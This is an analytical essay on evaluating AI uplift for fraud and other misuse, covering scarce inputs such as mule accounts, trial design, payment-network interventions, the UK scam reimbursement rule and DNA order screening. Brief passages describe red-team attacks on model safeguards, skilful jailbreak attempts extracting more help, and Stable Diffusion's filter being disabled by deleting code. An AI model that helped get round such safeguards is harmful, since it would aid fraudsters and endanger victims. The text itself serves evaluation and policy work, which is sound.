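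The ten factors that the experts considered do not include laundering. In the ransomware scenario, the group that rents out the software may handle the laundering. In several of the nine models, the researchers also assume that attackers always get the resources they need, and count any failure to do so as fewer attempts.

The models multiply the four quantities, so pass-through is complete by construction. A limit on payments would be easy to add to the invoice scenario, in which an amateur alters the bank details on a genuine invoice so that the money goes to a false account:

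completed frauds = min(attackers × attempts × chance of success, payments the available accounts can take)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 attackers each make five attempts a year and 2% of attempts succeed, for 100 frauds. With a model, 1,500 attackers each make eight attempts and 3% succeed, for 360 frauds. If the available accounts can receive only 120 payments, the increase shrinks from 260% to 20%. The payment limit would be uncertain, but the researchers already run thousands of simulations with values drawn from a range for each factor. They could do the same for this limit and report how often it reduced the number of frauds.

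Ransomware needs a different adjustment. A shortage of launderers protects victims only by discouraging attackers, so the evaluation should count it as a reduction in the number of attackers and attempts.

### Why the assumed offender decides the result

A test result depends on who is assumed to be using the model. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found unexplained labels for offenders, such as "low skilled" and "well-resourced". Several policies did not describe an offender, and only a few were specific. The policy of the company Magic, for example, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power.

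Two of Zhang's example profiles show why such details matter. One is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone, has several months and less than $1,000, and can use a shared university laboratory. The other is a criminal group of five with rented infrastructure, at least $50,000 and no more than a week for the job. A fair test would give each the time and resources in its profile, since a label like "moderately capable" could fit both.

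Zhang separates what offenders control from what they can afford to buy, and resources they own from those a third party can take away. The second distinction matters a great deal for accounts, which a bank can close, but it is easy to get wrong. Zhang places the criminal group in the tier for infrastructure that offenders control themselves, although a landlord could cut off anything the group rents.

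The scheme covers weapons and hacking. For fraud, an evaluator would also have to state how many receiving accounts the offender has, how long the accounts last, whether a launderer will deal with the offender and what share the launderer takes. Zhang wants developers to publish the profile before they see any results, as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. Otherwise a developer could choose the resources afterwards and get almost any answer.

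### Varying the model and the scarce input together

A better design varies access to both the model and the scarce input. Researchers recruit people who resemble the offenders of concern and randomly assign them to four groups: neither, model only, input only, and both. The table shows invented results for an offence in which 5% of offenders hold the input.

| Offenders | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift |
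|---|---|---|---|
| Without the input (95%) | 2% | 3% | 1 percentage point |
| With the input (5%) | 10% | 30% | 20 percentage points |
| All offenders | 2.4% | 4.35% | 1.95 percentage points |

The average in the bottom row weights each group by its size:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 0.95 + 1.00 = 1.95

About half of the total uplift comes from the one offender in twenty who has the input. An evaluator who tested only people without it would report an uplift of 1 point, roughly half the true average. An evaluator who gave it to everyone would report 20 points, about ten times the average. Both figures would be correct for the people tested but misleading as estimates for offenders in general.

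Random assignment matters because people who hold a scarce input in real life are probably also more experienced. If researchers compared a professional gang with beginners, they could not tell how much of the difference was due to the gang's bank accounts.

The weights need as much care as the experiment, because 5% of offenders may make far more than 5% of attempts. If each offender with the input makes ten attempts for every one by an offender without it, then among 100 offenders, the five with the input make 50 attempts and the other 95 make 95. The model adds ten successes in the first group and about one in the second, so the five offenders with the input account for over 90% of the uplift.

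The two groups without the input must also be much larger than the two with it. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), showing a rise from 10% to 30% among people with the input takes about 60 people in each group, while showing a rise from 2% to 3% among people without it takes about 3,800. A trial of ordinary size therefore cannot measure the effect on people without the input, even though they contribute half the average in this example. Researchers can first compare the groups that have the input, and for the other two measure progress through earlier steps, which more people complete. If a small trial finds no significant difference, they should not report that as evidence of no uplift.

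### When to supply, withhold or price an input

Supplying an input is right when the offenders of concern already have it, or when the aim is to measure the value of advice alone. The Active Site trial supplied a laboratory, so anyone who wants a figure for the general public has to multiply the result by an estimate of how many people have access to one.

Supplying the input also hides one of the ways in which a model can help, which is by obtaining it. Suppose that in the invented example the model helps some offenders to acquire the input, so that the share who hold it rises from 5% to 8%. Average success with the model becomes

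0.92 × 3% + 0.08 × 30% = 5.16%

and uplift rises from 1.95 to 2.76 percentage points. The four-group experiment would miss the additional 0.81 points, because in it the researchers decide who gets the input. To capture them, they need to withhold the input from some participants but leave a realistic way to get it, and then compare how many succeed with and without the model. This matters most for inputs that a model may be able to forge or talk somebody into providing, such as a bank account.

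When an input is for sale, researchers can include it in the experiment by pricing it. They give participants a budget and a price list and let them choose between, say, more receiving accounts and more hired help. A model that does the work of the hired help frees money for accounts, and the experiment records that benefit even though the model never touches an account. Widespread use of the model could push up the price of accounts, so the researchers should repeat the exercise with accounts priced at several times the current rate. If the model's benefit disappears at the higher price, the supply of accounts limits the offence.

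### Lawful stand-ins for unlawful inputs

A trial can't use real money mules or real victims, but it can use stand-ins if they keep the feature that makes the real input hard to get or use. A simulated receiving account that never closes, for example, would be useless.

| Input | Possible stand-in | Feature to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving account | Test accounts with play money, run with a bank's help | The bank can block a payment or close the account |
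| Launderer | A researcher playing the part | Takes a large share and turns some customers away |
| Contact account | An account on a private copy of a social network | The network removes accounts that behave suspiciously |
| Victim | A volunteer who has agreed to take part in a study involving deception | Reluctance to part with something of value |
| Dangerous biological material | A harmless substitute | Similar practical difficulty, and a supplier who checks orders |

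Banks and platforms know how quickly they close accounts, so they can help set realistic values. Realistic behaviour is harder to get from volunteers, because they risk almost nothing by installing an app, as in Gressel and colleagues' experiment. A study could let them risk part of their payment for taking part, but the sum would still be small, and an ethics board would rightly want it returned to them.

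Where evaluators cannot use even a stand-in, they have to rely on expert judgement. In the example safety case, one team tries to get new accounts after the developer has banned it, and experts then adjust the result for methods that the team could not lawfully use. This is a weakness, because the input the experts are guessing at may decide the outcome. Murray and colleagues' experience suggests that such guesses vary widely when the answer is a quantity, so an evaluator should publish the range of opinions as well as the average.

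### What to report and when to repeat the test

A single uplift figure leaves out most of what a reader needs. A trial report should give the offender's profile, state which inputs the researchers supplied, withheld or priced, and show the success rate in each of the four groups with its margin of error. It should also explain how the researchers estimated the share of offenders who have the input, and list the later steps that nobody tested. A fair summary of the invented trial would be that the model adds 20 percentage points for offenders who have the input and about 1 for those who do not, which averages 1.95 points if 5% have it.

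Publishing all four rates lets readers recalculate the average after some changes in the world without running a new experiment. If police intelligence suggests that 20% of offenders now hold the input, the average rises to 4.8 points (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20). The conclusion is sensitive to that share, since at 1% the average would be only 1.19 points.

A new model requires new trials of the groups that use one, as does a new way around an old model's safeguards. Zhang proposes that independent auditors check, at every major release, whether the developer's tests matched the profile it had declared. In the example safety case, a team attacks the safeguards for as long as the model is on the market, and any problem must be corrected within one month. In its simulation, risk exceeds the limit three months after the discovery of a general method for defeating the safeguards. That delay exists because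 a novice in the simulation needs a long time to complete an attack, so there would be no such margin for offences that take days.

Changes outside AI can also make a result obsolete. If criminals find a cheaper way to open accounts, or a laboratory begins to accept orders from strangers, the evaluation's stand-ins for these inputs are no longer realistic, and the groups that relied on them need to be tested again.

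### When a model-only test is an upper bound

Trials with four groups are slow and expensive, and a developer may have only weeks before a release. Tests of the model alone are still the right place to start. Mai and colleagues ran theirs without recruiting volunteers, and a developer can do the same before anyone outside the company has access to the model. If the model gives no useful help even to an offender who is assumed to have everything else, there is no uplift for a shortage of accounts or materials to limit, and the developer can skip the four-group trial.

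This reasoning works because a shortage of other inputs can only reduce the effect of improving one step. Assuming that the whole improvement carries through to the final outcome therefore gives an upper bound on the effect, and if that bound is low enough, its exact value does not matter.

The result is a ceiling only if the test draws out everything the model can do. Mai and colleagues used fixed scripts and simple attempts to defeat safeguards, and they expect that more skilful attempts would have obtained more help. The DeepMind team gave its model 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn. Zhang cites work by the AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they had a larger computing budget, so a test with a small budget can underestimate what a well-funded offender would get. If users can remove a model's safeguards, low scores that come from refusals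 are not a ceiling.

Test participants also need to have the complementary inputs. In the invented trial, people without the input gained 1 percentage point from the model and people with it gained 20. An evaluator who tested only the first group and called the result an upper bound would understate the gain by a factor of 20 for the offenders who matter most.

A test of success rates also can't set an upper limit on harm if the model changes the number of attempts. A 50% rise in the success rate combined with three times as many attempts multiplies harm by 4.5. Finally, the test has to cover every stage at which the model might help, including forging images, cloning voices and recruiting accomplices, because gains at separate stages multiply. A model that improves three stages by 30% each more than doubles the number of completed offences (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 is about 2.2), and an evaluator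 who tested only one of those stages would find a quarter of the increase.

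## How to choose where to intervene

An evaluation can show which input limits an offence, but somebody also needs a practical way to restrict that input. Email spam is one of the few cases where researchers identified a likely limiting input and then followed what happened when companies began to restrict it.

### Why banks were a better target than websites

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced how spammers made money from medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Most spammers only advertised the goods, for a commission, while organisations called affiliate programmes ran the shops and took the payments. The researchers gathered nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam in 2010 and placed more than 100 orders, using payment cards whose records let them see which bank received the money. Three banks handled the payments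 for over 95% of the goods advertised.

Spammers also depended on a few suppliers for domain names and hosting, but they could replace these cheaply. One company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domain names, and over 80% of the spam led to sites at 100 internet addresses. Yet many domain names cost less than $1 in bulk, and spammers could choose from thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers. A merchant account, which lets a business accept cards, was harder to replace because a new one took days or weeks to arrange and few banks would knowingly take such customers.

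Levchenko and colleagues measure the damage to the offender as a sum:

damage = cost of the replacement + income lost while arranging it

A hypothetical shop has sales of $10,000 a day. If it loses a domain name and replaces it in ten minutes for $1, the damage is about $70. If it loses its merchant account for ten days, it misses $100,000 in sales. It may also forfeit money that the bank is holding. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues report in *Priceless* (2012) that banks commonly keep back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds. For this shop, that is another $90,000 to $180,000.

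### What happened when the accounts closed

*Priceless*, the follow-up study, partly by the same researchers, covers 40 affiliate programmes over two years. During that time, brand owners began to make test purchases and complain to Visa and Mastercard, which could fine the bank responsible. With few exceptions, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows the result of the next attempted purchase after a programme stopped using an account.

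| Next order | No complaint about the old account (185 accounts) | Complaint about the old account (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed, with no later success | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly pushed sellers to another bank. Overall, they hardly changed the share of sellers who stopped taking payments, but the results differed by trade. Among pharmacies, 13% stopped after a complaint and 18% without one, compared with 38% and 18% among software sellers. The numbers are small (the 38% is six of 16 accounts), and accounts that closed without a complaint may have closed under some other pressure.

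Messages from the sellers are better evidence that the software campaign worked. In November 2011 one programme told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and it was closing while it looked for another. A forum member soon reported that every programme selling pirated software had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign succeeded because it covered all the programmes and pursued each new account, so even a bank that specialised in risky customers had no reason to accept the programmes. The pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable, and the complaints about it were less complete.

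Sellers who survived adapted. Some stopped selling brands that had complained. Others telephoned new customers or demanded identity documents to weed out investigators, which also put off real buyers. One advertiser said only about 10% of his orders were now going through. In 2010 close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct code for the type of business, but by 2012 nearly 70% carried a false one. McCoy's later *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes payment processors that built systems to filter out test purchases and shared blacklists.

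Some software sellers also tried PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently without success. But the spam case is a limited guide to scams, because someone shopping for cheap software will go elsewhere if paying is awkward, whereas a victim who trusts a scammer may spend an afternoon learning to buy cryptocurrency.

### Six questions about a possible target

The spam studies suggest six questions to ask about any input. The table answers them for the two inputs that differed most.

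| Question | Domain names | Merchant accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the input limit the offence now? | No, spammers could buy as many as they needed | Probably, since some programmes closed when they lost theirs |
| How many suppliers are there? | About 900 accredited registrars | Thousands of banks, but few that would take these customers |
| How long does replacement take? | Minutes | Days or weeks |
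| What do lawful users lose? | Little, if the site sells only illegal goods | Lawful businesses in risky trades may find it harder to get an account |
| Who can act, and do they want to? | Registrars in many countries, with uneven interest | Two card networks, under pressure from brand owners |
| Where will offenders go instead? | Another registrar | Another bank, or an account meant for a different trade |

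Anderljung and Hazell propose a way to calculate how much harm a measure prevents for each unit of value lawful users lose. They divide the total harm from misuse by the total value of lawful use, then multiply the result by how many times more strongly the measure affects misuse than lawful use.

Suppose a bank has 100,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to money mules, and each mule account causes £10,000 of harm. A new check closes half the mule accounts and, by mistake, 1% of the rest. It prevents £500,000 of harm and shuts out 999 honest customers. If an account is worth £100 a year to its owner, the check prevents about £5 of harm for every £1 of value lost. But somebody who needs the account to receive wages may lose £1,000 or more, and if all 999 customers lost £1,000, the check would do about twice as much harm as good.

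### Making banks pay for scams

The UK's rule on authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is deceived into sending the money, is a current intervention with a measured effect. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to a standard limit of £85,000 a claim. The firm that received the money pays half. Before the rule, receiving firms generally paid nothing, so they had much less reason to look for money mules among their customers.

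Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, compares the rule's first year with April to December 2023. The monthly value of scams sent through the country's main instant payment system was about 21% lower in the rule's first year, equivalent to a fall of £73 million a year. Many firms had introduced new monitoring to spot mule accounts. One firm told the evaluators that it would not have made major changes to its mule controls at that time without the rule.

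The evaluators had no comparison group, because the rule applied to every firm at once. Part of their evidence is that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five that had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut it by at most 23%. This fits the idea that liability changed behaviour, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next without any new policy. The fall also doesn't show that mule accounts were the bottleneck, since firms were warning customers and delaying suspicious payments at the same time.

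Some scammers probably moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics' estimates differ considerably depending on whether they attribute that increase to the rule.

| Item | Effect per year |
|---|---|
| Measured fall in scams | +£73 million |
| Firms' extra costs for prevention and administration | −£44 million to −£56 million |
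| Balance so far | +£17 million to +£29 million |
| Fall in scams not yet reported, if it matches the measured fall | +£18 million |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −£39 million |
| Balance with both | −£4 million to +£8 million |

Frontier Economics thinks the true balance is probably better, because scams would have grown without the rule, partly because of AI. That is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

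More recent figures suggest that the early gains may be fading. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), the banking association UK Finance counted £316 million in losses to this type of fraud in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier, and cases rose 25%. As the PSR explains, UK Finance counts a case when the firm closes the claim, and includes payments outside the rule. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so some of these losses date from much earlier. Late reporting is a less convincing explanation for the rise in cases, because about 69% were purchase scams, which people tend to notice when the goods don't arrive.

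The rule gives banks a reason to act. In its first 18 months, victims got back 88% of the losses it covers (PSR, 2026). But it gives no such reason to the companies through which scammers find their victims. UK Finance traces 58% of cases to online platforms and 16% to telephone networks, and each group accounts for a third of the losses. The average loss is therefore roughly £1,300 per case on platforms and £4,700 by telephone. Action by platforms could protect more people, while each scam stopped on the telephone network would save more money. UK Finance wants both industries to contribute to the cost of prevention, which would benefit its members.

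### Telephone numbers and criminal marketplaces

Criminals can cheaply replace the telephone numbers they use for fake accounts. If a police raid on the suppliers doubled the American price of verifying the Prince Group's 76,000 accounts, the gang would pay about $20,000 more. That is less than a tenth of the average victim's loss in the scam whose proceeds Jingliang Su laundered. A raid could do more damage by interrupting the supply, so its effect is better measured by how many days pass before numbers are easy to buy again.

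Platforms could make accounts more expensive by checking identities or charging a small subscription fee, two proposals that Anderljung and Hazell mention. At a hypothetical fee of $5 a month, 76,000 accounts would cost $380,000 a month, enough to matter even to a large gang. But ten million honest users would pay $50 million a month. Identity checks would cost most people less, but AI can now forge the documents, and some lawful users have good reasons to stay anonymous.

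Closing a criminal marketplace separates buyers from sellers without removing either. Sundriyal and colleagues note that BreachForums emerged quickly after the authorities took down RaidForums, a forum for stolen data, in 2022. A marketplace for launderers might be harder to replace, because a client has to trust a launderer with all the proceeds of a fraud, while someone who buys a bad batch of passwords loses only what they paid for it. To find out, investigators would have to track the total amount laundered across all the successor markets, since the amount on the closed market falls to zero even if the launderers and their clients move elsewhere.

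Sundriyal and colleagues hope that their map of the Dread forum will help the police choose people to target. The 8.8% of users who were active in three or more stages of fraud wrote almost half of all posts and comments. The trade may depend on these users, but someone who writes a lot can still be easy to replace. Removing a launderer who rarely posts but has reliable bank contacts might do more damage.

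### Payment networks and abusive images

Visa and Mastercard can pressure many businesses besides sellers of pirated software. Boise State Public Radio's *Credit Cards Under Pressure To Police Online Expression* (2013) reports that major card companies had decided to stop serving websites that published police mug shots and charged people to remove them. The *Mastercard Impact Report*, by the adult industry's trade body, the Free Speech Coalition, describes rules that Mastercard introduced for adult websites in October 2021. Among other things, sites had to have effective policies against trafficking and abuse and give Mastercard access to their restricted pages on request.

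The same power could be used against apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Restricting these apps would do little harm to lawful users. Anderljung and Hazell discuss DeepNude, a program for removing women's clothing in photographs, and argue that if a tool does more harm than good, a restriction that destroys its value is "a blessing, not a curse". This reasoning doesn't extend to general image generators, which have many lawful users.

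Payment is a bottleneck only for people who sell images or apps. The forum member who charged $1 a picture in 2023 needed a way to collect the money, but someone who makes a picture of a classmate with a free program does not. Removing an app from stores would affect more of these casual users, since many would not know how to install a model themselves. Neither blocking payments nor removing apps would have done much about Grok on X, because the platform supplied both the image generator and the audience.

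Lawful businesses are also at risk. *Revenue Chokepoints*, a book chapter on payment and advertising companies, warns that these companies' freedom to decide what is "inappropriate" can harm sites that operate lawfully. A card network is effective against an abusive app because it has a large market share and few alternatives, but this also makes its mistakes more harmful to everyone else.

### Screening orders for DNA

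Companies that make DNA to order are a promising place to intervene against projects that depend on it. Most lawful orders do not resemble anything dangerous, so the burden on honest customers should be modest.

Screening for dangerous orders works only if nearly every supplier does it. Suppose nine of ten suppliers catch every dangerous order and the tenth doesn't screen. An attacker who picks a supplier at random succeeds one time in ten, but an attacker who knows which one doesn't screen succeeds every time. Better software at the other nine wouldn't stop that attacker. The campaign against pirated software worked for a similar reason, because it left sellers with no obvious bank to turn to.

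Horvitz's tests show that upgraded screening programs can recognise many redesigned proteins. No one has measured the effect on attacks, which are too rare to count. Screening also doesn't stop an attacker from collecting materials from nature or taking them from a laboratory where they already work. For chemical weapons, Anderljung and Hazell think that checks on synthesis companies and controls on ingredients are likely to matter even more than restrictions on AI.

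### The case for acting at the model

The six questions also apply to AI models, and the answer on the number of suppliers is fairly good. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that all of the most capable models are closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer, and that three companies lead the field. A safeguard at one of these companies applies to all its users, whether they want to defraud a pensioner or break into a hospital's computers. Protecting the potential victims separately would involve thousands of banks, hospitals and platforms.

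A developer also has evidence that nobody else has, such as users' conversations with its model. A bank sees a payment but not the conversation that led to it. OpenAI could link the accounts of a suspected Cambodian scam network by what its members asked ChatGPT to do. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers look for patterns across many requests, since a single request is often ambiguous. They also favour keeping records and adding watermarks so that an output can be traced. Records and watermarks do little to stop misuse directly, but they help others respond to it and place very little burden on lawful users.

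Restricting an AI model works better against some kinds of misuse than others. Anderljung and Hazell compare the design of toxins with targeted phishing. In 2021 two researchers changed a drug-discovery program to reward toxicity, and within hours, on an ordinary laptop, it had listed more than 40,000 molecules, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents. Few people have a lawful reason to want such a list, and a developer could offer the program online, block the most toxic results and approve exceptions for researchers. But a phishing email may look just like ordinary marketing, so a filter strict enough to stop it would interfere with much lawful writing.

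A developer can add safeguards to a closed model or withdraw it, but once the developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. Anderljung and Hazell mention that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Because published weights can't be recalled, there is reason for more caution before a release than after it. A developer who waits too long can still publish the weights later.

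Rare catastrophes are another reason to intervene at the model. With fraud, a government can try a measure, look at a year of losses and adjust. But if the 0.3% risk of a very large outbreak that Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave for 2028 applied every year, it would take centuries to learn from experience which input had been the bottleneck. Suppose that safeguards on models cut this risk by a tenth. An outbreak that kills 100,000 people would then be 0.03 percentage points less likely each year, which would save an average of 30 lives a year. The one-tenth reduction is a guess, but a government that waited for proof would not act until after an outbreak.

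### The case for defending further downstream

Rescorla thinks that safeguards on closed models are only modestly effective and that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical, because they can turn to open models (whose weights are public). He concludes that policy has to focus on the effects of misuse. In terms of the six questions, the problem is replacement. An offender whom OpenAI has banned can resume as soon as he sets up an open model that can do the job, but has to wait if none can do it yet. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which are open, have historically trailed the best closed models by about six months to a year, although recent ones are already competitive on some tasks.

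Safeguards on leading models therefore mostly delay misuse. The delay can still be valuable if others use the time, for instance by improving banks' identity checks before every gang has a good forger. Safeguards can also frustrate less sophisticated offenders, such as many of the forum users whom Hughes and colleagues studied.

Measures further downstream have the advantage of applying whether or not the offender used AI. The British reimbursement rule covers victims whether they trusted a chatbot or a person reading from a script. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar point about disinformation, preferring fact-checking to detectors for AI content. People who act later also know more about what is happening. Anderljung and Hazell observe that a question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from the person who defends it, and the developer often cannot tell which.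 A bank that sees money arrive in a new account and leave within the hour has much better evidence.

But some harms have no good defence downstream. By the time a platform removes a sexual image, the victim's colleagues may have seen it, and no defence covers every place where someone could release a toxin. Defenders also have to keep paying for protection. If models cut the cost of attacks faster than the cost of defence, defenders will have to spend more each year even if the defence works.

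### When two measures are better than one

The best place to act can change. The invented gang, for example, has enough staff for 400 victims, contact accounts for 300 and receiving accounts for 60. Suppose a chatbot safeguard halves the conversations the gang can hold, and a new bank rule halves its receiving accounts. The table gives completed frauds a month for the original gang and for the same gang with 500 receiving accounts.

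| Receiving accounts before any measure | No measure | Conversations halved | Receiving accounts halved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 500 | 300 | 200 | 250 | 200 |

The safeguard prevents no frauds by the small gang, but it prevents more frauds by the large gang than the bank rule does. A government that tested it only on small gangs might drop it, and would then be unprepared when the gangs found more accounts. With one gang of each size, the safeguard prevents 100 frauds, the bank rule prevents 80, and the two together prevent 130. The combined effect is smaller than the sum of 180 because only one input limits each gang's result.

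If each attempt instead has to pass several stages, each with its own probability of success, the effects of the measures multiply. Halving both the share of victims who come to trust the scammer and the share of payments that arrive would cut completed frauds by three-quarters. This makes a second measure more worth funding than it would be if the gang had a surplus of one input.

For fraud, it makes sense to begin with payments, where a measure can work against every gang that uses banks, and to add safeguards at the model where they burden lawful users little. For sexual images of a real person, measures at the generator and the platform have to come first, because most of the offenders need no payment. For biology, a failure is unlikely but would do enormous harm, which justifies acting at both the model and the suppliers before anybody knows which matters more.

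### What to monitor

Price and volume together can show which change is under way. The table applies if receiving accounts initially limit fraud and nothing else changes.

| What has happened | Price of a receiving account | Completed frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Banks close mule accounts faster | Rises | Fall |
| A model makes conversation cheaper | Rises | Stay the same or rise slightly |
| Forged documents make accounts easier to open | Falls | Rise |
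| Victims start to pay in cryptocurrency instead | Falls | Stay the same or rise |

The last two rows are signs that accounts are ceasing to be the bottleneck, and that measures against conversation or advertising may soon prevent more fraud than further pressure on banks. A bank regulator that watched only the price of accounts might miss this and take the increase in the second row for a success.

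Scam volumes have to include the routes that a measure does not cover. In Britain, these are payments abroad and to cryptocurrency exchanges, where the estimated value of scams rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. That growth began well before the reimbursement rule, so displacement cannot explain all of it. Counting scams by the date of payment keeps old losses separate from new ones, but complete figures on investment scams then take a year or more. The PSR plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use to reach victims, which should help to show whether pressure on platforms would work.

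Regulators should also count the honest customers who lose an account or cannot open one, since they rarely appear in fraud statistics. Where the law allows it, a new rule could start at some banks a few months before the others. Scammers might move to the banks that had not yet started, so the comparison would need to track total fraud as well as fraud at each bank. Even so, a staggered start would show the rule's effect much more clearly than starting everywhere on the same day.
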